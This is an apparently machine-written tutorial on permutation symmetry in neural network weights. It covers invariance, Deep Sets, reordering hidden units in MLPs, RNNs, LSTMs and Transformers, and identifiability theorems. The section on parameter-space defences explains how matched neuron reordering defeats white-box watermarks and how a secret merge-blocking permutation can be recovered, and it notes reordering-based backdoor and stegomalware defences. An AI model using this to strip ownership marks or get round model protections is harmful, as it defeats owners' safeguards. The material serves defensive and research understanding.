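# Permutation symmetry in neural networks and what it means for defences that act on the weights

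## Permutations, invariance and equivariance

Permutation symmetry is a redundancy in how a neural network stores the function it computes. A network passes its input through many small internal units, and adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly each unit responds to the others. The internal units have no natural order, so listing them in a different order and rearranging the connecting weights to match changes the numbers in almost every position in the file but leaves the network's answer to every input the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen.

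Jacobson (2024) points out in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry* that someone who only trains and tests a single network can ignore the symmetry. It matters to people who handle the weights directly. An engineer who averages two models entry by entry needs their units in the same order. A company that hides an ownership mark at fixed positions in a weight file can lose the mark if a thief reorders the units. A company that wants to make its weights useless to others may try to keep the order secret.

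### Layers and hidden units

The simplest networks, called feedforward networks or multilayer perceptrons, work in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b (the bias) and applies an activation function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of h is the value of one unit, also called a neuron. Row i of W holds the weights that unit i applies to the input. The next layer repeats the operation on h, so column i of its weight matrix holds the weights that its units apply to the value of unit i. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, defines a whole network this way, layer by layer from the input, with no activation function after the last matrix. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A user who only sends inputs and receives outputs never sees their values.

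An elementwise activation function applies the same rule to each entry of its input separately. The most familiar example is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, two successive layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

### Permutation matrices

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by it reorders the entries:

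```
      0 1 0           2            -1
P  =  0 0 1     x  = -1     Px  =   3
      1 0 0           3             2
```

The first row of P has its 1 in the second column, so the first entry of Px is the second entry of x, and the other rows work the same way. The transpose Pᵀ (P with rows and columns exchanged) undoes the reordering, so PᵀPx = x. There are six ways to order three entries, and n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways to order n entries. For a weight matrix W, PW puts the rows in the new order and WPᵀ does the same to the columns.

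### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is permutation-invariant if reordering its input leaves the output unchanged, so f(Px) = f(x) for every permutation matrix P. It is permutation-equivariant if reordering its input reorders the output in the same way, so f(Px) = P f(x) for every P. The table illustrates these definitions with four functions applied to the vector above. The matrix M in the last row adds twice the second entry to the first and leaves the other entries unchanged.

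| Function | Value at x = (2, −1, 3) | Value at Px = (−1, 3, 2) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the entries | 4 | 4 | invariant |
| ReLU | (2, 0, 3) | (0, 3, 2) | equivariant |
| Softmax | (0.27, 0.01, 0.72) | (0.01, 0.72, 0.27) | equivariant |
| Multiplication by M | (0, −1, 3) | (5, 3, 2) | neither |

One numerical example can refute a symmetry but cannot establish it, so the first three rows need an argument. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. ReLU applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after applying it gives the same result. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, replaces each entry xᵢ by exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Reordering the entries reorders the numerators in the same way and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the outputs are reordered in the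 same way too.

Multiplication by a matrix M is not generally equivariant, because each position in the matrix has its own weight. For M to be equivariant, MP must equal PM for every permutation matrix P, which means PMPᵀ = M. The operation PMPᵀ shuffles the diagonal entries of M among themselves and the off-diagonal entries among themselves. Only a matrix with one number all along the diagonal and one number everywhere else is unchanged by every such shuffle. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved the corresponding result for a network layer, where the allowed matrices are λI + γ11ᵀ (I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones). Equivariance therefore reduces the number of free weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs from a million to two, λ and γ.

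If M is not equivariant to a permutation P, replacing it with M′ = PMPᵀ gives M′(Px) = PMx. Changing the weights can therefore compensate for a reordering, and much of the subject depends on this.

### Building invariant functions

If g is equivariant and f is invariant, then f(g(Px)) = f(P g(x)) = f(g(x)), so the composition f∘g is invariant. A similar calculation, written out in *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the composition of two equivariant functions is equivariant. A designer can therefore stack any number of equivariant layers, however complicated, and finish with a pooling step, such as a sum or a maximum over all elements, and the output will not depend on the order of the elements.

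Zaheer and colleagues gave this recipe its standard form:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), with the sum running over all x in the set X

Here φ processes each element separately, and ρ turns the sum of the results into the answer. For example, to compute the variance of a list of numbers, let φ(x) = (1, x, x²). For 2, −1 and 3, the sum is (3, 4, 14), from which ρ computes the variance as 14/3 − (4/3)² = 26/9.

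Any function of this form is invariant. Zaheer and colleagues also proved the more surprising converse, that every invariant function has this form when the elements come from a countable collection. We can show this for finite sets by numbering the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and letting φ map element k to 10⁻ᵏ. The set of elements 2 and 5 then has the sum 0.01001. The positions of the 1s identify exactly which elements are present, so ρ can map each sum to the right output.

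That trick of packing a whole set into one number does not carry over to continuous functions of real numbers. For elements from an uncountable collection, Zaheer and colleagues proved a result only for sets of fixed size and conjectured that the decomposition holds exactly in general. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) notes that some invariant functions have no such decomposition. The maximum of a set has no continuous decomposition if φ produces fewer numbers than the set has elements. If φ produces as many numbers as the set has elements, every continuous invariant function has a continuous decomposition.

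These limits concern how compact the sum can be, and the architecture does well in practice. Zaheer and colleagues used three equivariant layers to classify three-dimensional objects into 40 classes with about 90% accuracy. Each object was given as an unordered cloud of 5,000 points.

### Symmetry of the inputs and symmetry of the parameters

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. In Deep Sets, reordering the inputs with a permutation P doesn't change the output, so f(Px; θ) = f(x; θ) with the same weights. A parameter symmetry is instead a change g of the weights that preserves the function the network computes, so f(x; gθ) = f(x; θ) for every input x and all weights θ.

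A network can easily have the second kind of symmetry without the first. Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1·ReLU(x₂)

On the input (5, 2) the hidden units have the values 3 and 2, and the output is 11. On (2, 5) they have the values 0 and 5, and the output is 5. The order of the inputs matters, as it should if x₁ is a person's income and x₂ their debt. Swapping the hidden units instead changes the rows of the first weight matrix from (1, −1), (0, 1) to (0, 1), (1, −1), and the second matrix from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The output on (5, 2) is still 11, because the same two terms are added in the other order, and the new network agrees with the old one on every other input too.

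This is the Deep Sets sum again, with hidden units as the set elements. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the hidden units in networks of this shape are unordered because the output is a sum over them. In deeper networks the same compensation works layer by layer. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states that hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L then allow at least n₁! × … × n_L! relabellings. For one layer of 1,000 units, that is about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷. The number of possible orders does not measure how hard it is to find the right one.

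Suppose instead that someone swaps the rows of the first matrix and leaves the second matrix as it was. The network now computes 3·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which gives 9 instead of the correct 11 on the input (5, 2). This reordering is unmatched because the adjoining weights were not rearranged to compensate, so the model fails for anyone who lacks the inverse permutation. A matched reordering includes that compensation, so the model still works for everyone.

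Nearly all networks have this parameter symmetry, but a designer can remove it. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists several ways to do so, including sparse wiring that gives each hidden unit its own fixed pattern of connections, so that the units are not interchangeable. Networks can also have parameter symmetries other than reordering. In a ReLU network, one can double all the weights entering a hidden unit and halve all those leaving it: 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 1.5·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). Other symmetries hold only for particular weights. If every weight leaving a unit is zero, the weights entering it can take any values without changing the output. *Interfaces and Modules* calls such cases accidental, and calls symmetries that hold for all weights universal.

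The literature often uses "permutation invariance" for both the input symmetry and the parameter symmetry, which can mislead readers. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) uses the term for architectures such as Deep Sets that ignore the order of their inputs. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) use it to mean that an ordinary network computes the same function after a matched reordering of its hidden units.

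Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, deliberately use "permutation equivariance" for two different properties. A Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each piece of text (a token) as a vector. Its encoder is equivariant to a reordering of the tokens with no change to its weights. Reordering the coordinates inside every token's vector also requires changing the weight matrices, mostly from W to P⁻¹WP, where P is the permutation matrix. When a paper claims a permutation property, readers should therefore check whether it requires changing the weights.

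### Parameter-space defences

A parameter-space defence protects a model by transforming or inspecting its stored weights. Other defences filter the model's inputs or outputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. The input filter STRIP perturbs an incoming image in many ways and flags it if the prediction hardly varies. Parameter-space defences scan the weights for anomalies, or check that nobody has altered the model file since its release.

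Filtering leaves a gap when an attack targets the weights, because tampering with them affects every later use of the model. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) addresses this gap with a keyed transformation of the network's channels, which obscures the sensitive directions in the weights, and redundant encoding, which makes some errors correctable.

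Some defences that act on the weights use reordering. PaRaMS, for instance, aims to stop model merging, in which someone combines the weights of several models that share a common ancestor. In the model's two-layer blocks, it replaces W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ, with P secret. This is a matched reordering, so the published model works as before, but a merge combines unrelated units. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can recover P by comparing the protected weights with the public ancestor.

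Some of these uses do not depend on secrecy. Peng and colleagues remove backdoors by reordering a copy of a suspect model and training a path between the copy and the original on clean data. Users can also reorder a downloaded model to scramble any data hidden in its weights. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this defence to all of a language model's parameters.

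Reordering neurons can also defeat a defence. A white-box watermark is an ownership mark that a verifier reads from inside the model. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) found existing schemes uniformly fragile against permuted neurons. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, shows why. A matched reordering changed the model's raw output scores by at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, but verification failed because the positions stored in the owner's key now pointed to the wrong units. The watermark was still in the model, and pairing up units with similar responses restored the order and made the mark readable again.

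Other defences work the same way however the units are ordered, and the terms "invariant" and "equivariant" describe them exactly when they are treated as functions of a network's weights. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) gives the overall size of the weights, the square root of their summed squares, as an example of an invariant quantity. A list of which weights to delete is equivariant, because reordering the units means reordering the list in the same way.

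A fingerprint, a signature that an owner computes from a model to recognise copies, should be invariant under reordering. *SELF* (2025) builds one from singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Relabelling the axes does not alter the stretching, so PMQ has the same singular values as M for any permutation matrices P and Q. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) proves that its fingerprint is unaffected by three common kinds of reordering in language models. A fingerprint that is invariant under reordering can still change under other parameter symmetries. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but generally changes the singular values of both matrices.

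## Why hidden units can be reordered in feedforward and recurrent networks

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

To reorder its hidden units with a permutation matrix P, replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The output bias b₂ stays as it was, because it belongs to the output units. The new network computes

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x)

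The first equality moves P past σ, which is valid because σ acts elementwise and is therefore permutation-equivariant. The second uses PᵀP = I. Neither step depends on the input or the values of the weights, so the symmetry holds for every network of this shape.

For example, let W₁ have the rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), let W₂ be (3, −1), and use ReLU with no biases. On the input (1, 2) the three versions of the network behave as follows:

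| Version | Rows of W₁ | Hidden values | W₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (−1, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, −1) | 14 |
| Matched swap | (−1, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 5) | (−1, 3) | 14 |
| Only W₁ swapped | (−1, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 5) | (3, −1) | −2 |

The unmatched swap leaves the output unchanged for some inputs. On the input (−1, 2), both hidden units have the value 3, so their order makes no difference and all three versions output 6. In practice, even a matched swap can change the last digits of the output, because the computer adds the same terms in a different order and rounds the intermediate sums.

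### Deeper networks and convolutions

In a deeper network each hidden layer can have its own permutation. Layer l receives its inputs in the order Pₗ₋₁ and delivers its outputs in the order Pₗ, so its weights have to change on both sides:

Wₗ becomes PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ, and bₗ becomes Pₗbₗ

The factor Pₗ₋₁ᵀ undoes the reordering of the layer below, and Pₗ introduces a new one, which the layer above undoes. P must be the identity at the network's input and output, since users expect both in their usual order. Chijiwa describes the possible reorderings as a group, which means that applying two in succession gives another reordering and that each has an inverse.

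For example, a network with hidden layers of three and four units has 3! × 4! = 144 equivalent settings. They are all different as long as no two units in the same layer have the same incoming weights and bias.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, whole channels can be reordered, but individual pixels cannot. *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ to such a layer by treating each filter kernel as a single entry of the matrix, with output channels as rows and input channels as columns. The numbers inside a 3 × 3 kernel stay where they are, because moving them would change which neighbouring pixels the filter compares. Many networks end by flattening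 the channels into one long list for an ordinary layer. Each channel then occupies a block of the list, so reordering the channels requires moving whole blocks of columns in the next weight matrix.

Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. It treats each channel separately, so it works in any channel order as long as the means, standard deviations, scales and shifts are in the same order as the channels. In symbols, Pa ⊙ Pb = P(a ⊙ b), where P is a permutation matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Reordering the filters but not the stored means is an unmatched reordering.

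### Skip connections tie layers together

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output: hₗ = σ(Wₗhₗ₋₁) + hₗ₋₁. If the units in the two terms are ordered differently, the sum combines values that belong to different units. The output must therefore keep the input's order, so Pₗ = Pₗ₋₁. Some skip connections first multiply hₗ₋₁ by a weight matrix M. Replacing M with PₗMPₗ₋₁ᵀ then converts the input's order to the output's, so the two layers can be reordered independently.

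Residual networks (ResNets), a common design for image recognition, consist of blocks joined by skip connections. Suppose a network has four blocks in a row, each with an inner layer and an output layer of 64 channels and a plain skip connection around it. Each inner layer can have its own permutation, but the four output layers and the input to the first block must share one. That leaves five free permutations instead of nine, or about 3 × 10⁴⁴⁵ possible orders instead of 9 × 10⁸⁰¹. This reduction hardly helps someone guessing at random, but it does help someone working out the order from evidence, because every layer that shares the permutation provides evidence about it.

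Li and colleagues also tried to remove the symmetry. They worked on federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies entry by entry. To keep the units aligned across copies, they add a fixed position code eᵢ to the input of unit i's activation function, or multiply the input by it. The code is a number that depends only on the unit's position and stays in place when the weights are reordered, so a matched reordering now changes the output. Stronger codes made this change larger but slightly reduced accuracy.

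Position codes do not prevent someone who edits the weights on purpose from reordering the units. With the additive code, a layer computes σ(Wx + b + e). Such a person can replace W by PW as before, and the trained bias b by Pb + Pe − e. The layer then computes σ(PWx + Pb + Pe), which is the original output in the new order, and the next layer can undo the reordering as usual. A similar correction to the weights works for the multiplicative code if none of its entries is zero. Position codes can still help honest participants stay aligned.

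### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a hidden state h between steps:

hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b), yₜ = Chₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ the output. The same matrices W, U and C serve at every step. To reorder the hidden units, make these replacements:

- W becomes PWPᵀ
- U becomes PU and b becomes Pb
- C becomes CPᵀ
- the initial state h₀ becomes Ph₀

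The recurrent matrix W needs P on both sides because its rows and columns refer to the same units. Row i holds the weights into unit i, and column i holds the weights from unit i to the units at the next step. Suppose the new network's state before step t is Phₜ₋₁. Its next state is then σ(PWPᵀPhₜ₋₁ + PUxₜ + Pb) = Phₜ, and its output is CPᵀPhₜ = yₜ. Since the state starts as Ph₀, it stays in the new order at every later step. If we unrolled the network into a feedforward one with a layer for each step, every layer would need the same permutation because the layers share their weights.

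The initial state must be reordered along with the weights, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a recurrent ReLU network has two units, where W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), U is the column (1, 0), C is (1, 3) and h₀ is (1, 0). On the input 1, the next state is (2, 0) and the output is 2. Swapping the units gives W the rows (3, 0) and (2, 1), and changes U to (0, 1), C to (3, 1) and h₀ to (0, 1). The next state is then (0, 2) and the output is still 2. If h₀ is left at (1, 0), the next state is (3, 3) and the output is 12. Many programs start from a state of all zeros, which reordering doesn't change. But a program that saves the state partway through a sequence and loads it into a reordered copy of the model can still give wrong outputs unless it reorders the saved state too.

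### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

Most recurrent networks in practical use have had gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much each unit remembers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a cell state c alongside its hidden state h. Writing s for the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, one step is:

```
input gate          i  = s(Wi x + Ui h + bi)
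forget gate         f  = s(Wf x + Uf h + bf)
output gate         o  = s(Wo x + Uo h + bo)
candidate           g  = tanh(Wg x + Ug h + bg)
new cell state      c' = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g
new hidden state    h' = o ⊙ tanh(c')
```

Each gate has its own weights, but all the gates must share one permutation because of the entrywise products. Suppose f = (0, 1) and c = (5, 7), so that the network forgets the 5 and keeps the 7. Reordering the cell state but not the forget gate gives (0, 1) ⊙ (7, 5) = (0, 5), so the network forgets the 7 and keeps the 5 instead. The terms f ⊙ c and i ⊙ g and their sum require f, c, i and g to have the same order, and the last line requires o and h to have that order too.

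A matched reordering of an LSTM layer therefore replaces every input matrix W by PW, every recurrent matrix U by PUPᵀ and every bias b by Pb, with the same P for all four gates. It also reorders the initial hidden and cell states, and the columns of any weight matrix that next takes h as input. Because the gates share P, a layer of n units has n! orders rather than (n!)⁴. Software often stacks the four gates' matrices into one array with 4n rows, and P then has to act separately on each block of n rows.

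The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state, but the same argument applies. Its reset gate r multiplies the old hidden state h to give r ⊙ h, and its update gate z blends h with a candidate n to give z ⊙ h + (1 − z) ⊙ n. These operations are elementwise, so the units of r, z and n must be in the same order as those of h.

### Sign flips and rescaling

The derivation for one hidden layer required only that P be invertible and commute with the activation function. Any other matrix T with both properties also gives a symmetry, which replaces W₁ with TW₁, b₁ with Tb₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix would qualify, but a nonlinear function applied entry by entry allows far fewer. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that permutations work for any elementwise activation, while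 the remaining symmetries depend on the activation.

The function tanh is odd, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, show that for odd activations meeting some mild conditions, the matrices that commute with the activation are exactly the permutations combined with sign flips. For n units there are 2ⁿn! such matrices, so ten units have 3.7 billion equivalent settings, compared with 3.6 million from reordering alone. An LSTM unit also has a sign flip, which reverses the signs of its candidate's weights and bias, every weight that multiplies its hidden state, and its initial hidden and cell states. The gates' outputs stay the same.

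ReLU is not odd, since ReLU(3) = 3 but ReLU(−3) = 0. Its extra symmetry is the rescaling already described, which works for any positive factor c because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Sign flips and permutations give a finite number of equivalent settings, but rescaling gives a continuous family because each hidden unit's factor can be chosen freely. A permutation and a rescaling combine into a matrix with one positive number in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) notes that rescaling and then permuting reaches the same settings as permuting and then rescaling.

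### When the function determines the weights

In 1990, Hecht-Nielsen asked whether networks have other symmetries besides reordering and the sign or scale changes. This matters to anyone who wants to keep weights secret. Nobody can learn the order of the hidden units from a network's outputs, because every order gives the same outputs. But if there are no other symmetries, the outputs determine the weights up to reordering and sign or scale changes, at least in principle.

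*On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, co-written by Hecht-Nielsen, studied transformations of the whole weight space that preserve every network's function. For tanh networks with several layers, it concluded that every smooth transformation of this kind is a combination of permutations and sign flips. This leaves open whether two particular networks could compute the same function because of some coincidence in their weights.

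Héctor Sussmann settled this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the theorem for a network with one input and one output:

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

Call the network reducible if any of the following holds:

- a unit has no effect on the output (aᵢ = 0)
- a unit ignores the input and is constant (bᵢ = 0)
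- two units have the same incoming weight and bias
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias with opposite signs

In each case, dropping the useless unit, moving the constant into d or merging the pair gives a smaller network that computes the same function. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. He also proved that a network of this kind is larger than necessary only in these four cases.

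The argument depends on different tanh curves being linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with or without a constant, is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. If two irreducible networks agree on every input, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh curves that is zero everywhere. Each curve must then cancel against another, which cannot be in the same network because the network is irreducible. So every unit has a partner in the other network with the same weights, or with all signs reversed.

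The result was soon extended to other networks. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised equivalent weights for one hidden layer with a much more general activation function. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that, apart from technical exceptions, the outputs of a tanh network of any depth on all inputs determine its number of layers, their widths, and its weights, though the weights only up to permutations and sign flips.

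Albertini and Sontag proved uniqueness for continuous-time recurrent networks in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993) and for discrete-time ones in their *Identifiability* paper. In the discrete theorem, two networks that start from a zero state behave identically exactly when a permutation with sign flips relates them, provided both meet several conditions. The activation must be odd and smooth, flatten out for large inputs, and have a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, which excludes polynomials. Every unit must receive some input directly and contribute directly to some output, and no two units may have the same input weights up to sign. The inputs must also be able to steer the linear part of the system to any state. Almost all weight settings satisfy the conditions on the weights. The behaviour of a linear system constrains its weights far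 less, because any change of basis in the state space leaves that behaviour the same.

In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag let the initial state be arbitrary. The key condition is now observability, which means that for any two different initial states, some sequence of inputs produces different outputs. Uniqueness needs this because two initial states that always led to the same outputs could be exchanged undetected, and no reordering of the units would account for the change. A unit that cannot affect the output, either directly or through other units, violates the condition. These theorems cover plain recurrent networks with odd activations, so they do not apply to ReLU networks or to the gates of an LSTM.

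### Uniqueness for ReLU networks

A comparable result for ReLU networks came only in 2020, because ReLU has a corner at zero and outputs zero for all negative inputs. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered networks with a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose weights match those of any "general" network with the same architecture and function, up to permutation and rescaling. Almost all networks are general; the term excludes degenerate cases such as networks with weight matrices of less than full rank.

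The proof recovers the weights from the function's folds, which are the places where its slope changes. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and it folds where a unit switches on or off. The first unit in the numerical example at the start of this section switches along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, which gives its weights (1, 2) up to a common factor. Units in the first layer make straight folds, while units in later layers make folds that bend where they cross those of earlier layers, so the crossings show which layer a fold came from. If the folds do not cross, that information is missing. Phuong and Lampert therefore had to build a network with enough crossings, and their theorem shows only that such networks exist.

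Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weights with positive measure has no symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. Positive measure means that randomly drawn weights have some chance of landing in the set. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, covered nearly all the remaining architectures. They showed that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open region of weight space where the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling, even when degenerate weights are included in the comparison.

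Small weight changes can therefore alter the function in at most as many independent directions as there are parameters minus hidden units. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine parameters including biases, so its function can vary in at most seven directions. Each hidden unit removes one direction because it can be rescaled without changing the function. Reordering the units doesn't reduce the number further, because it moves the weights between separate points rather than along a continuous path.

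All these results concern exact agreement over a whole region of inputs. They do not establish how many queries an attacker would need, or how close the weights of two networks must be if their outputs agree only approximately.

### Duplicate units

De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) observe in *Find the Lady* that the order of completely identical units cannot matter. If k of the n units in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the n! possible orders give only n!/k! different weight files.

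If two units share only their incoming weights, the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 3 and −1 therefore have the same effect as 2 and 0, or 100 and −98. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) calls such units clones and shows that every uniqueness theorem needs a condition excluding them, whatever the activation. Excluding clones isn't always enough. An activation that clips every number to the range from 0 to 1 leaves an already clipped number unchanged, so one can insert an extra layer that passes values along without changing the network's output.

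Two units can also agree on some inputs without being interchangeable. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two units in an image classifier whose outputs on a test image pointed in exactly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 1). Their weights were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.02.

A redundant unit also changes how the equivalent settings are arranged in weight space. For an irreducible tanh network, they are isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proved that for a reducible network with one hidden layer, a path of straight segments connects any two of them without changing the function. A spare unit makes this possible, like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. To move a unit, its incoming weights are first copied to a blank unit, whose weights are all zero. This has no effect on the function because the blank unit's outgoing weights are still zero. The outgoing weights are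 then shifted gradually from the old unit to the new one, keeping their sum constant. Finally, the old unit's incoming weights are set to zero, which makes it the new blank. If half the units or fewer could compute the function, seven segments are always enough.

### Dead units and other hidden symmetries

ReLU networks have further symmetries that depend on the particular weights, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that these too occur on a set of positive measure. Grigsby and colleagues call them hidden symmetries and describe four ways they arise.

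A unit can be dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input. For example, a unit in a second hidden layer that computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) is always zero because h₁ and h₂ are never negative. Changing its incoming weights slightly, or its outgoing weights by any amount, does not affect the network's output, so an ownership mark stored in those weights would be easy to erase.

Sometimes two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, and the weight between them then has no effect on the network's output. For example, let u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), and let a unit in the next layer compute ReLU(v − 1 + wu). If w ≤ 0, this unit is active only when x < −1, where u is zero, so every w ≤ 0 gives the same function.

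A later ReLU can also erase detail that earlier layers created, along with the effect of the weights that produced it. Lastly, the values in a layer may lie in a flat, lower-dimensional subspace. For example, if the second of two units is always twice the first, and the next layer gives them weights a and b, then only the sum a + 2b affects the output.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures, with the input as wide as the hidden layers. For each setting, they measured the number of independent directions in which the function could vary. A network without hidden symmetries is expected to reach the theoretical maximum, and the table gives the share of settings that did.

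| Number of layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth makes hidden symmetries more likely, while widening the input and the layers together makes them less likely. With the input fixed at five dimensions, however, widening the hidden layers made them slightly more likely. The method tests a finite sample of inputs and can miss weight changes that affect the output, so the true share of networks without hidden symmetries may be higher. The networks were also untrained, and training could raise or lower that share.

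Sussmann's theorem implies that, in a tanh network with one hidden layer, weight changes other than reordering units and flipping their signs can preserve the function only if some unit could be removed. Grillo and Montúfar proved that this fails for ReLU networks. They constructed an open region of weight settings where no smaller version of the architecture can compute the network's function, yet the weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing that function. Pruning a ReLU network to its smallest size therefore does not guarantee that reordering and rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve its function.

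## What can be reordered in a Transformer

A Transformer represents each token of its input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, by a vector of d numbers. Let X be the matrix that has these vectors as its rows. Each layer has two parts: attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their result to what was there before:

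X becomes X + Attention(Norm(X)), and then X + MLP(Norm(X))

The running total is called the residual stream. The normalisation step, Norm, rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Because the tokens are the rows of X, weight matrices multiply X from the right, so the matrix products in the formulas for feedforward networks appear in reverse order, with W₁P in place of PW₁.

Attention consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token:

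```
Q = X W_Q      K = X W_K      V = X W_V
A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √k)
head(X) = A V W_O
```

Here k is the number of coordinates in a query. Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and token i receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i. W_O converts this average back to d coordinates, and the outputs of the heads are added.

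### Token order

Suppose we reorder the tokens, replacing X by PX. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, so the score matrix QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ. Softmax treats each row separately and is equivariant within a row, so A becomes PAPᵀ. The output of the head is then

PAPᵀ · PV · W_O = P · AVW_O

Attention is therefore equivariant to permutations of the tokens, with no change to its weights. The MLP, the normalisation and the additions treat every token alike, so a stack of such layers is equivariant too. A model built only from these parts would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

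Language models need word order, and they get it in several ways. GPT-2 and BERT, two early Transformer language models, add a learned position vector to each token's vector. If E holds the token vectors and T the position vectors, the input is E + T. Reordering the words with a permutation matrix P gives PE + T, which differs from P(E + T), so the model as a whole is not equivariant. In BERT, the layers after this addition are still equivariant, because reordering the rows at that point moves each token's position vector along with the token.

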